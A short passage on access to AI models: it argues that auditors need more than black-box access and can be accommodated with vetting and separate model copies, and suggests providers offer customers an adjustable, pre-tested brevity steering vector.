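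Auditors have a stronger claim to internal access than ordinary customers, because some of what they need to find may never show up in the text they test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that they need more than black-box access. Auditors are also easier to accommodate. There are few of them, the provider can vet them and have them work on its premises, and they can use a separate copy of the model that doesn't serve customers. These arrangements largely remove the objection about speed and reduce the risks of theft and misuse.

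For the customer with the rambling assistant, a provider could find a brevity vector itself, test it over a safe range and let the customer adjust only its strength. This way, the provider wouldn't have to expose hidden states or run a vector supplied by a customer.
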